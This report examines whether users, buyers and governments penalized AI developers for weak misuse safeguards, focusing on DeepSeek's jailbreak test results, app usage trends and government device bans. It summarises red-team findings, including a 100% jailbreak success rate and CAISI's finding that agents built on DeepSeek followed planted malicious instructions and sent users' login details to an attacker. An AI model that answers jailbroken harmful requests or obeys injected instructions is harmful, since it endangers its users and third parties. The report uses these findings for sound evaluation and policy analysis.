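# Whether users, businesses and governments penalized AI developers with weak misuse safeguards

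## What would count as a penalty for weak misuse safeguards?

A misuse safeguard is any measure that stops a person from using an AI model to do harm. Developers of large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States or DeepSeek in China, can train a model to refuse some requests, run separate systems that block dangerous ones, watch for signs of abuse and check who their customers are. Developers differ widely in how much of this they do. Every system the UK government's AI Security Institute had tested by its first trends report, in December 2025, could still be bypassed in some way, and protection varied across companies, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*.

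Much of the work on misuse safeguards is voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the scientific evidence on AI risks, describes developers' published safety frameworks as the most detailed voluntary risk management now in use, and adds that they differ substantially in scope and enforceability. The strength of safeguards therefore depends a good deal on whether anyone penalizes careless developers. Buyers can do so when a user deletes an app, a company switches suppliers or a government cancels a contract. A buyer penalty here means a loss of users, sales, contracts or access that a buyer imposes because of a weakness in the product. Buyers had several occasions to impose one between January 2025 and late 2026, but most of these also involved disputes about privacy, offensive images, Chinese ownership or the conduct of war.

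### What the safeguards do, and what people confuse them with

The definition of misuse safeguards in the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* covers technical measures that developers use to prevent people from getting harmful information or actions from a model. Checks on who holds an account also count as safeguards here, because they let developers limit the riskiest abilities to people they have vetted.

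A well-protected model has several safeguards against dangerous requests. The developer trains the model to refuse them. A safety classifier, which is a separate automated system, blocks requests and answers that look dangerous. The developer may also identify the account later through monitoring and close it. Users can try to get past these safeguards with a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model to give answers that should be blocked, for instance by rewording the request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. Testers also try jailbreaks and report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers during these attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes that rate as falling but still relatively high. It also describes fundamental limits to protecting an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

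Classifiers need extra computing power, and they produce false positives, which are harmless requests they block by mistake. For example, a biology student asking about a pathogen can look like someone who wants to spread it.

This report is mainly concerned with catastrophic misuse, which means using a model to help cause mass harm, chiefly through biological or chemical weapons or large cyberattacks. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, filed in October 2026, gives cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons as examples of misuse, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

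Four other complaints about AI products often travel under the same word, "safety".

Data privacy concerns what the supplier does with the customer's information. A company that cares about privacy may ask for zero data retention, a contract term under which the supplier stores neither the company's requests nor the answers to them. This can directly weaken misuse safeguards, because the supplier has no records to search later for signs that someone was preparing an attack.

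Offensive output is material that shocks people or embarrasses whoever put the chatbot on a website. The line between offensive output and misuse isn't always clear. Sexual images of real people made without their consent are misuse and have real victims, but they fall far short of mass harm. A developer can guard well against one of these harms and neglect the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the safety frameworks give less emphasis to intimate imagery and unlawful surveillance than to the risks they focus on.

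Companies also worry that an AI tool will leak their files, write insecure code or let an intruder into their systems. These are risks to the buyer, whereas misuse safeguards mostly protect people with no connection to the buyer.

Limits on military use differ from misuse safeguards. They are terms a supplier sets for a known, lawful customer, whereas safeguards are aimed at people the supplier would rather not serve at all. The Pentagon has demanded "all lawful use" terms, which require a supplier to allow every legal use of its model. If a defence ministry drops a supplier for refusing such terms, that does not count as a penalty for weak safeguards, because the ministry is punishing the supplier for restricting use.

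### Why a buyer might not pay for protection

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, illustrate it with a 2018 Volkswagen recall over a brake fault that threatened other drivers and pedestrians as well as the people inside the car. The car's buyer was also at risk, whereas someone who buys an AI model to summarise contracts gains almost nothing from its refusal to help with nerve gas. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares many potential AI harms to pollution and tobacco because society may bear costs that the developer does not.

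An example with invented numbers shows the size of the gap. A company sells a chemistry-tutoring app built on a supplier's model and sends the model a million requests a year. A safety classifier would wrongly block one request in a thousand, and each blocked request would cost the company $5 in refunds and support. Without the classifier, there is a one-in-a-million chance each year that somebody uses the app to help cause a $10 billion disaster. The classifier would prevent nine in ten such disasters. If one happened, the company could lose at most what it is worth, $50 million.

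| Invented figures, per year | For the company | For everyone, the company included |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm avoided | $45 | $9,000 |
| Cost of harmless requests blocked | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Net result | −$4,955 | +$4,000 |

The classifier is worth having overall, but the company should refuse it if it considers only its own finances. The company would break even only if the classifier wrongly blocked nine requests per million rather than a thousand, or if the supplier cut the price by about $5,000. The example also overstates the company's incentive to buy the classifier, because it assumes the attacker uses the company's own app. If he opens an account elsewhere instead, the company has no exposure, and its choice of supplier does nothing to stop him.

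Formal models point the same way, with a caveat about what they cover. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider selling to several competing firms. Each firm's cost per unit of output is

$$c = a + \frac{b}{n^{\beta}}$$

where $a$ is the cost with a perfectly trained model, $n$ is the effective amount of safety training data, $\beta$ is how quickly such data reduces accidents, and $b$ is the extra cost the firm suffers because training is imperfect. A typical accident in this model is a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The agency's reputation suffers, so $b$ is large and the agency will either do more safety training itself or pay the provider to do it. Competition among the buying firms even pushes them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider, however, may spend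 too little, because the fees it can bargain for do not capture everything its spending is worth to the others.

Tsoy leaves catastrophic risks out of the model, but the formula suggests that where their harm falls on strangers, the buyer's $b$ is close to zero and no amount of extra safety data lowers the buyer's costs. Tsoy also assumes that more safety training never makes an AI model less useful. That assumption is too optimistic for classifiers with false positives, and dropping it further weakens the buyer's case for paying.

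*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) reaches a related result for a danger other than misuse, AI agents that divert resources to their own purposes. In its model, investors account for their own exposure to a shared loss but treat its probability as fixed, so each ignores how much their own investment adds to that probability. A customer choosing a chatbot is in much the same position regarding the risk of a biological attack.

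Even a buyer who cared about misuse safeguards would struggle to find out which product had better ones. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the slang for a car with hidden faults. If buyers cannot tell good products from bad, sellers of good products cannot charge more for them. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) simulates such a market for AI systems, where a good system brings the user a gain and a bad one a loss, and some of the bad ones score just as well on measured accuracy. When nobody discloses anything, the study's participants can rely only on their own experience over repeated trials. Experience is not enough to judge misuse safeguards, because a customer who never asks for anything dangerous could use a model for years without learning whether it would have refused.

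Outside testing is of limited help in judging safeguards. Askell and colleagues compared the problem to aviation software, which passengers cannot evaluate, and warned that waiting to see which products fail is a poor strategy when a failure might be irreversible. Airlines have regulators and common standards, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there are no standardised external audits of AI safety frameworks and that developers vary widely in how much they tell the public about their safeguards. Raconteur, a British business publication, points out that safety institutes in different countries use different assessments, and advises firms that even the most trusted suppliers cannot guarantee safety. Attack success rates are also not enough to judge how dangerous a model is, because a weak model that answers every question about pathogens may know too little to help anyone,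 while a strong one that answers one question in fifty could be dangerous.

### The argument that safety sells

The 2019 paper that lays out these problems also makes a serious case for the other side. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time and included the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, argue that safer and more secure AI systems "will tend to have a higher market value". Customers who prefer safe products will avoid unsafe ones or pay less for them. A company that releases something harmful also damages its reputation and invites lawsuits and burdensome rules. If it expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years, it has good reason to take the harm seriously from the start.

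Applied to misuse, this argument requires only that buyers think ahead about their own interests. A bank would not want to read that terrorists used the same assistant it had just given to all its staff. A company that builds its product on a poorly protected model may have to rebuild it when a new law takes effect or the developer suddenly withdraws the model. A buyer who cannot inspect a supplier's engineering may also take visible care over biological weapons as a sign that the supplier is careful in general, so good safeguards could win sales even from customers who never think about catastrophe.

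The headline of Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* credits Anthropic's focus on safety with helping it win over big business. That is a journalist's summary, and corporate buyers could easily use "safety" to mean accuracy or data protection rather than safeguards against misuse. Time's *Inside Anthropic*, whose full headline presents safety as a possible winning strategy, also reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, worried while at OpenAI that market incentives could undermine safety.

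Anthropic's prospectus partly supports the argument. In it, Anthropic warns that failing to manage AI safety risks could damage its brand and business, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, and that people could sue over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But companies going public routinely list as many risks as they can identify, so these warnings are evidence only that Anthropic considers such losses possible, not that any customer has left. One warning also weakens the argument. Anthropic says a serious incident at any leading developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, in a passage that Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes. If so, careful rivals would bear some of the consequences of a developer's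 carelessness, which reduces that developer's reason to be careful.

Askell and colleagues observe that a company cannot pay out more than it has, so even with liability it may give too little weight to disasters that would cost more than that. They offer the drug industry as an example of companies competing to reach the market first without sacrificing safety. They think the most likely reason is that regulation and liability, together with market forces, have made drug makers bear more of the cost of failure.

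Theory alone will not settle this question, so the evidence has to come from what buyers did. The two economic models described above are purely mathematical and use no data on purchases, and in January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* found no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market.

### Telling a penalty from something else

Government decisions are harder to interpret because governments both buy AI and regulate it. When an agency picks a chatbot for its staff, its choice shows what at least one customer will pay for. When a government stops other people from using a product, as with the 2026 order that took Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 offline, it overrides the market, and the order is not evidence of what those people would have chosen.

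Some measures fall between a buyer's decision and a government order. A device ban keeps an app or service off government-owned devices and networks. It takes the form of an order, but it counts here as a buyer's decision because the government is deciding about its own equipment. A supply chain risk designation is a US government finding that bars a supplier's products from specified government work. It also rests on the government's power over its purchasing, but it can affect the contractors who do that work. Two US bodies recur in these cases. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for federal agencies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models, and buyers can learn of a weakness from its results without being required to act on it.

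Five questions, put to each case in turn, sort out what the buyer was reacting to.

1. Was the weakness known when the buyer acted? DeepSeek's sudden popularity in January 2025 shows indifference to weak safeguards only for the period after test results were public, and only among people who had a chance to hear of them.

2. Did the buyer name it? A memo, a contract notice or a public statement that mentions help with weapons or cyberattacks is good evidence. One that mentions servers in China is evidence about privacy or foreign ownership. Buyers do not always give their real reasons, so silence weakens a case without destroying it.

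3. How large was the loss? A cancelled pilot project matters little to a company with billions in sales. Reports of AI companies' income often give a run rate, which is current revenue scaled up to a full year and not revenue booked in a year, so a lost contract has to be set against the right figure.

4. Did it last? A customer who leaves in the week of a scandal and returns the next month has imposed a very small penalty, and a developer can afford to wait it out.

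5. Does another explanation fit as well? Often several do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, discusses why Anthropic's revenue grew "only" 45% in the third quarter of 2026 and mentions data retention problems with Claude Fable, several models that people disliked, an impressive competitor and perhaps the season. Nobody could read a verdict on misuse safeguards out of that number. The same trouble affects claims about developers' behaviour: *Two Anthropics* (2026) notes that rival companies' similar safety frameworks may owe as much to shared regulatory pressure as to Anthropic's example.

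The same questions apply to purchases that went ahead. A buyer who knew of a serious weakness, had a comparable alternative and signed anyway chose not to penalize the developer, so xAI's contracts with the US government are as relevant as any cancellation. Customers who leave a well-protected model because it blocks too many harmless requests also count as evidence, but they are penalizing strong safeguards rather than weak ones.

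## Did users avoid DeepSeek after tests showed it answered harmful requests?

Few people outside the AI industry had heard of DeepSeek before it released R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 was an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at mathematics, coding and scientific reasoning, and it reportedly cost about $6 million to train. DeepSeek also offered a free chatbot app, which topped the American download charts within a week. Within two weeks of R1's release, several security firms had shown that the model would answer almost any harmful request if the user used a jailbreak.

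Few users seem to have left DeepSeek because of the tests. Downloads stayed high for weeks after the results came out. DeepSeek lost much of its audience later in 2025, but when and where that happened fits competition from other chatbots much better than a reaction to the tests.

### The first surge came before most of the tests

*DeepSeek AI Tops App Downloads, Surpasses ChatGPT but Faces Global Scrutiny* (GuruFocus, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's app became the top free app on Apple's US store on 26 January. It also cites an estimate by Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use, of 16 million downloads in the app's first 18 days. If those days began on 15 January, the launch date in Semafor's *DeepSeek AI underscores consumers’ willingness to embrace Chinese tech* (2025), they ended on 1 February. Cisco, the American networking company, published the best-known safety test on 31 January,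 so only people who installed the app in the last day or two of that period could have seen the results before downloading it.

Other security firms had published a little earlier. KELA's *DeepSeek R1 Exposed* (2025) is dated 27 January. In *DeepSh\*t*, Martin, Stangl and colleagues (2025) tested R1 for the security firm HiddenLayer and urged caution in deploying it.

| 2025 | DeepSeek's app | Published safety tests |
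|---|---|---|
| 15 January | Launch | |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 | |
| 26 January | No. 1 free app on Apple's US store | |
| 27 January | | KELA describes security flaws in R1 |
| 28 January | No. 1 free app on Google's US store | |
| 30 January | | Martin and colleagues urge caution |
| 31 January | Still No. 1 on Apple's store | Cisco reports a 100% attack success rate |

The download totals are rough. Appfigures' *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT* put the app at about 99,000 downloads on US iPhones a few days before it took first place. Semafor, citing a third tracking firm, reported just over 2 million downloads worldwide by 28 January, almost 70% of them in the previous three days. *MMM* (Lee, 2025), a post on Sensor Tower's blog, gives more than 23 million in 19 days, well above the 16 million in 18 days that GuruFocus reported, citing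 the same company. Whichever estimate is right, evidence of how users reacted to Cisco's findings has to come from February onwards.

### What the tests found

Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests, and ran the same automated jailbreaking program against each model. Cisco also had people check the automatic scoring.

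DeepSeek's R1 complied with all 50 harmful requests. Futurism reported that Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, complied with 96% of requests and OpenAI's o1-preview with 26%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 36%.

| Model | Requests answered, out of 50 | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |
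| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 | 96% | 86% to 99.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 36% | 23% to 51% |
| o1-preview | 13 | 26% | 15% to 40% |

The last column does not come from Cisco. It follows from the size of the sample. Suppose R1 would answer a share $p$ of all requests like these. The chance of it answering 50 out of 50 is then $p^{50}$, which falls to 2.5%, the usual cut-off for the lower end of such an interval, when

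$$p = 0.025^{1/50} \approx 0.93$$

R1 might therefore refuse as many as 7% of such requests, and the test does not show that it is weaker than Llama. If the two models were equally weak and refused two requests between them, both refusals would come from the same model about half the time by chance. The gap between R1 and the bottom two models in the table is far too large to be due to chance.

So anyone who stopped using DeepSeek because of this test had almost as much reason to stop using Llama, but many readers would not have known that. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, reported the results in Fortune on 2 February and compared R1 only with o1-preview.

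The result also covers much more than catastrophic misuse. HarmBench's seven categories include misinformation, harassment and copyright violations as well as chemical weapons, according to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*. The test spread only 50 requests over all seven, so probably no more than a handful concerned weapons. Cisco also had a commercial interest, since its report names its own product, AI Defense, and advises businesses to use safeguards from outside suppliers. Enkrypt AI, whose findings appear in Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous content than other large language models*, is a security firm too.

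The US government's tests make it hard to dismiss the result as marketing. On 30 September 2025 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. R1-0528, an update of R1 and the most secure of the three, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI wasn't neutral either. The same announcement quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But political bias would have to distort the measurements a great deal to produce such a large gap between similarly secure models.

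CAISI also found that AI agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. In a simulation, some of the hijacked agents sent the user's login details to the attacker. Because hijacking endangers the customer, even buyers who didn't care about harm to others had a reason to stop using DeepSeek.

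CAISI evaluated DeepSeek again in the spring of 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) puts the new model about eight months behind the leading American models and finds it cheaper than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks. The published results cover only ability and cost and include no jailbreak tests, so customers who wanted CAISI's measurements of DeepSeek's safeguards still had to rely on those for the 2025 models.

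### Use after the tests

A week after Cisco's report, DeepSeek's app was still among the three most downloaded free apps on both Apple and Google devices, according to Krebs on Security's *Experts Flag Security, Privacy Risks in DeepSeek AI App* (2025). Ariel (2025), in *Is AI Here to Stay?*, estimates that the app was downloaded 20 million times in February, making it the tenth most downloaded app in the world. By early March, installs had fallen to about 300,000 a day, less than half the February average of some 700,000. Excitement was fading, but installs were still too high to suggest a boycott.

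People were using DeepSeek's app as well as installing it. By February it was second only to ChatGPT on phones, with 15% as many users, according to *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (2025), a ranking by the venture capital firm a16z. Those users spent slightly more time in the app each week than Claude's users spent in Claude's app.

Web traffic rose just as sharply. In *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) tracked visits to American and Chinese chatbot sites from 135 countries. Visits to the Chinese sites rose from 136 million in December 2024 to 763 million in February 2025, the month after Cisco published its test results. Their share of the total rose from 3% to 13% over the same period, mostly because of DeepSeek.

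The share then dropped to roughly 6% by August 2025. Total traffic had grown to 8.2 billion visits a month by then, so 6% was about 490 million visits, a third fewer than in February. Wang and Siler-Evans found that the other Chinese chatbots kept growing through 2025, so the loss must have been DeepSeek's. Their data exclude phone apps, access by software and copies of the model that people run on their own machines.

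By CAISI's count, downloads of DeepSeek models from model-sharing sites had risen by nearly 1,000%, or about elevenfold, since January 2025. NIST's announcement doesn't give the number of downloads, and downloads don't show how many people used the models. Still, developers' downloads grew sharply as evidence against DeepSeek's safeguards accumulated, and many of those developers were better able than the public to understand that evidence.

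The app later declined slowly from a very high level. It was the third most downloaded AI app in 2025, behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by 9to5Mac. By the end of May 2026 it had less than 5% of the world market for AI assistants, The American Bazaar (2026) reported from the same firm's data. In China it had 130 million monthly users in June 2026. CIW's *China’s AI app market has one leader and one stalled challenger* (2026) calculates that this was 20.3% fewer than a year before, although the time spent in the app per user had more than doubled.

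DeepSeek also still attracted people to new products. In November 2026 it claimed 1.54 million daily users for DeepSeek Harness, a tool for running AI agents that it had launched less than three months earlier (Zhang, 2026, *DeepSeek Harness reports over 1.5 million daily active users*). The number is the company's own, and Zhang's article appeared in Chinese state media.

### Why use rose and then fell

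Price helps explain DeepSeek's rise. Ariel (2025), in *This Is What Users Really Think About DeepSeek, China’s ChatGPT Rival*, analysed early reviews of the app and found that 14% of the positive ones mentioned leaving ChatGPT to save money. Wang and Siler-Evans doubt that price mattered much overall, because every major chatbot had a free version and about 98% of ChatGPT's users paid nothing. Both can be right if DeepSeek won over a minority who had been paying for ChatGPT or kept reaching the limits of its free version. Price doesn't explain DeepSeek's fall, since it was still free in the summer of 2025.

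Model quality and novelty explain adoption better. Wang and Siler-Evans also looked at language support and China's AI diplomacy and found that neither explained much. They concluded that Chinese chatbots had probably kept a small share of traffic because they weren't good enough. After R1 narrowed the quality gap, that share rose in all 135 countries. The study did not test whether safeguards influenced use, and it does not establish what drives users' choices once a model is good enough.

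In July 2026, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released a model named Kimi K3, and the news sent so many people to its app that it briefly passed Grok, xAI's chatbot, in daily downloads. *GenAI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026) compares this with DeepSeek's first appearance. *AI App月报* (Du and Luo, 2026), a monthly review in the Beijing News, reports that Kimi's monthly users in China rose 62% that month while DeepSeek's fell 15.9%. Kimi did not take all the users DeepSeek lost, because 13 of the 20 largest AI apps shrank in the same month. But the episode shows how quickly these users move when a new model gets attention.

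The explanations are also easiest to separate in China, because users there had no reason to distrust DeepSeek as a foreign company and were not affected by other countries' restrictions on the app. In the second quarter of 2025, DeepSeek's monthly downloads in China fell by 72% to 22.6 million, and its monthly users fell by 9% to 170 million. Tech Edition (2025) reported that users were leaving for apps better suited to office work and study. Doubao, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, overtook DeepSeek. Dislike of weak safeguards may have contributed, but ordinary competition is enough to explain the decline.

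Outside China, politics and privacy probably did matter. Chinese chatbots' share of traffic rose from 5.1% to 35.3% in Yemen but only from 0.4% to 4.4% in the United States. Wang and Siler-Evans found the largest gains in developing countries and countries with close ties to China, and the smallest mainly among American allies and partners. R1's safeguards are equally weak in Germany and Yemen, so it is hard to attribute this pattern to them unless people in allied countries cared far more about safeguards. Simpler explanations are concern about Chinese servers and official restrictions in places such as Italy, South Korea and Taiwan, which kept some people from using the app.

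Ariel's analysis of early reviews also lists no complaint that DeepSeek was too willing to help with something dangerous. Ariel found that 83% of DeepSeek's reviews were positive, compared with 89% of ChatGPT's. Among DeepSeek's negative reviews, 37% mentioned censorship or privacy, 20% trouble logging in and 20% slow answers. The people who complained about censorship wanted the app to refuse less. Most of these reviewers probably wrote before they could have heard of Cisco's test, so their reviews can't establish how people reacted to it.

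Several readers who commented under Cisco's report knew about the test results and still thought a model that refused less was a better product. One called the lack of blocking "a feature". Others thanked Cisco for the warning and hoped people would avoid DeepSeek. The commenters were few and self-selected, but their disagreement means the same test result can attract some customers and repel others.

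Research on refusals suggests the first reaction is not unusual. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports an experiment in which people rated a model's responses to different kinds of requests. Their ratings depended mostly on whether the answer matched their expectations and how far it seemed to comply, and less on the motive behind the request. A safeguard is useful because it stops the few people with bad motives, but these participants gave it little credit for distinguishing them from everyone else.

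### What people say they want

In a Gallup survey, 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly as a result, and 9% preferred speed. From that result, one might expect more people to have avoided DeepSeek. But the question combines safety with data security, so someone who cared only about privacy would have chosen the same answer as someone who feared a biological attack.

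For its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between mandatory standards for the most advanced AI systems and no regulation. They preferred standards by 78% to 8%. The institute campaigns on the issue, and "no regulation" is about the least attractive alternative it could have offered. Respondents also preferred standards to a ban on more powerful AI, by 66% to 21%, so they were not simply picking the strictest option.

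*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a more careful method in seven countries, including China, India, Germany and the United States. Participants judged invented regulatory proposals that differed in several respects, which lets researchers work out how much each feature matters to people. Participants generally put safety ahead of innovation and preferred public regulation to self-regulation by companies. However, the proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, not members of the public misusing a chatbot.

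One poll asked about something close to catastrophic misuse. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) surveyed 1,082 US adult citizens and found that 76% opposed AI tools giving instructions for making weapons, while 7% supported it. The same share, 76%, opposed AI tools that produce "undressed" images of real adults, so respondents didn't single out mass harm as a special case. The word "weapons" also covers both homemade guns and nerve gas.

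None of these surveys asked people to give up anything as customers. Other surveys, which look at behaviour, find that people use products they distrust. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily, although most are deeply sceptical of AI. F-Secure, which sells security software, surveyed 1,500 people in the United States and Britain for *AI chatbots* (2026). It found that 83.9% of active users had at least two worries about chatbots but still used them every week.

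Someone could sincerely want strict rules for AI and still see no point in giving up DeepSeek. A law binds every developer, but one customer who switches doesn't stop anyone else from misusing DeepSeek.

Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Only 9.7% had used DeepSeek in the past month, and 0.6% relied on it as their main assistant. Low awareness could explain some of this, since fewer than half had heard of DeepSeek. Among those who had, about 22% had used it in the past month, the same proportion as for Perplexity, a small American competitor. If DeepSeek's test results had put Americans off it, its proportion should have been lower than Perplexity's, although the appeal of a free app could be hiding some effect.

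Zou also ran an experiment to put prices on features. Each participant made six choices between two imaginary subscription plans, or neither. The plans differed in monthly price, in whether staff could read conversations, in whether the company trained its models on them and in whether answers contained sponsored material. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature, and each extra dollar, changed the chance that people picked a plan. Dividing the first number by the second gives a value in dollars:

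$$\text{value of a feature} = -\frac{\beta_{\text{feature}}}{\beta_{\text{price}}}$$

Each $\beta$ is the estimated effect of a feature, or of one more dollar, on people's choices. They most valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations, at $11.20 a month. When offers are hypothetical, people tend to say they would pay more than they actually do, but the ranking of features is still informative.

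The experiment did not include misuse safeguards among the features, so it did not measure how much users would pay for them. The same design could easily do so by adding a plan whose supplier blocks requests for help with weapons, and stating how often it wrongly blocks harmless requests. Zou found that these users would pay more to avoid human review than to avoid anything else in the experiment. Human review is one way a developer can follow up on a suspicious account, so this finding gives some reason to doubt that consumers will reward protection.

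## Why did governments ban DeepSeek from official devices?

Officials turned against DeepSeek much faster than consumers did. On 24 January 2025, four days after R1's release, the US Navy told its personnel not to use the company's models. By late 2026, US bans covered the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies' most sensitive systems and the civilian agencies. Governments nearly always cited concerns about where officials' data would go or about having a Chinese company's software on their networks. One department in Florida also cited DeepSeek's failure to refuse harmful requests, but it based its decision on privacy.

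### What governments ordered

Governments restricted DeepSeek in three ways. Most banned it from official devices. Privacy regulators in Italy and South Korea blocked the public app, acting as regulators rather than as customers. The third measure, a purchasing ban, stops agencies from buying a product and can also apply to companies that sell to those agencies.

*DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) surveys the measures governments took in the first year. In the table, "none reported" means that published accounts of a measure mention no such ground.

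| Date | Issued by | Instrument | Scope | Stated ground | Harmful answers or missing safeguards named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Jan 2025 | US Navy | Device ban | Any work-related use, even on personal devices | Security and "ethical concerns" about the model's origin and use | Not specifically |
| 28 Jan 2025 | Pentagon's network agency | Device ban | Unclassified network | Defence data reaching China | None reported |
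| 30 Jan 2025 | Italy's privacy regulator | Privacy block | Data of people in Italy | Breaches of EU privacy law | No |
| 30 Jan 2025 | US House of Representatives | Device ban | Official House use | Criminals using DeepSeek to spread malware | Only malware aimed at users |
| 31 Jan 2025 | NASA | Device ban | Agency data and networks | Protecting agency data | None reported |
| Early 2025 | Taiwan's government | Device ban | Officials' use | Security risks | None reported |
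| 4 Feb 2025 | Australia's Home Affairs Department | Device ban | Government systems and devices | Data collection, exposure to foreign orders | None reported |
| Early Feb 2025 | South Korean ministries | Device ban | Ministry access | Privacy and data protection | None reported |
| Feb 2025 | Texas | Device ban | Government-owned devices | Links to China | None reported |
| Feb 2025 | New York | Device ban | State-managed devices | Foreign surveillance | None reported |
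| 11 Feb 2025 | Virginia's governor | Device ban | State devices and networks, public universities | Login data reaching a Chinese state company, weak encryption | None reported |
| 17 Feb 2025 | South Korea's privacy regulator | Privacy block | New downloads of the app | Breaches of privacy law | None reported |
| 20 Feb 2025 | Florida's Department of Financial Services | Device ban | Department devices and network | Privacy, Chinese access to data | Yes |
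| Dec 2025 | US Congress | Law on use and contracting | Pentagon, its contractors, intelligence systems | None given | No |
| 24 Jul 2026 | US Department of Homeland Security | Purchasing and removal order | Civilian agencies and their contractors | Data reaching China, malware | In one account only |

The Navy, the Pentagon, Italy and the House all acted before Cisco published its jailbreak results on 31 January, so they cannot have been reacting to those results. Most of the others acted afterwards and could have cited Cisco.

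Several governments treated DeepSeek as one more untrusted foreign product. Christakis and Raj report that Arkansas banned it together with the social media apps RedNote and Lemon8, and that Nebraska's order covered applications owned by affiliates of the Chinese Communist Party. Australia banned DeepSeek with the same kind of direction it had used against TikTok in 2023 and would use against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky 17 days later, according to the Department of Home Affairs' list, *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*. The TikTok and Kaspersky directions had nothing to do with whether a chatbot would explain how to make a weapon.

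Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the ban was based on security assessments, not DeepSeek's Chinese origin, according to Firstpost's *Australia bans DeepSeek on govt devices over national security concerns*. InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices* reported that Stephanie Foster, the official who issued the direction, told agencies to manage the risks from DeepSeek's "extensive collection of data" and from foreign orders to hand it over. The second risk depends on where the company is based, so the security concerns were not clearly separate from DeepSeek's origin.

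### How an official's question could reach Chinese intelligence

The data-flow argument begins with what DeepSeek collects. In the Florida Department of Financial Services' *Chief Financial Officer Directive 2025-01* (2025), Jimmy Patronis, then Florida's chief financial officer, listed data including the user's date of birth, email address, phone number, chat history, device model, IP address, payment details and keystroke patterns, along with everything the user types or uploads. Oregon's officials were especially worried about keystrokes, because a person's typing rhythm can identify them. DeepSeek later told South Korea's privacy regulator that it had never gathered keystroke data and had drafted the keystroke part of its policy before deciding what to collect.

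DeepSeek stores users' data in China, according to its privacy policy. South Korea's regulator also found that DeepSeek had sent device information and the text of users' prompts without proper consent to several companies in China and the United States, including a ByteDance affiliate, according to MLex's *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses* (2025). DeepSeek described this as a cloud and security measure, but the regulator thought sending whole prompts was unnecessary, and DeepSeek stopped sending them in April 2025. Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, cited research that found code in the app capable of sending login details to China Mobile, a state-owned company barred from operating in the United States.

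Patronis quoted Article 16 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which lets intelligence officials enter restricted premises, question organisations and individuals, and read or collect their files. The Czech cybersecurity agency relied on the same law in its warning about DeepSeek. A promise in a privacy policy offers little protection under such a law, because DeepSeek may be unable to refuse officials who ask for its records.

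Those records could be useful to a foreign intelligence service. Thousands of civil servants' questions, combined with public information, could show what an agency is working on and who works there, even though a single question about a contract may reveal very little. Markwayne Mullin, the US secretary of homeland security, wrote in a letter that the data could produce "actionable intelligence on U.S. persons and/or government programs" (quoted in CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*).

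Mullin was describing a theft that could happen. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, went further and claimed to have evidence that the Chinese Communist Party was already using DeepSeek to steal Americans' data. The argument for a ban is reasonable even if Gottheimer was wrong, because a government does not need proof of theft to keep its files off a server it doesn't trust.

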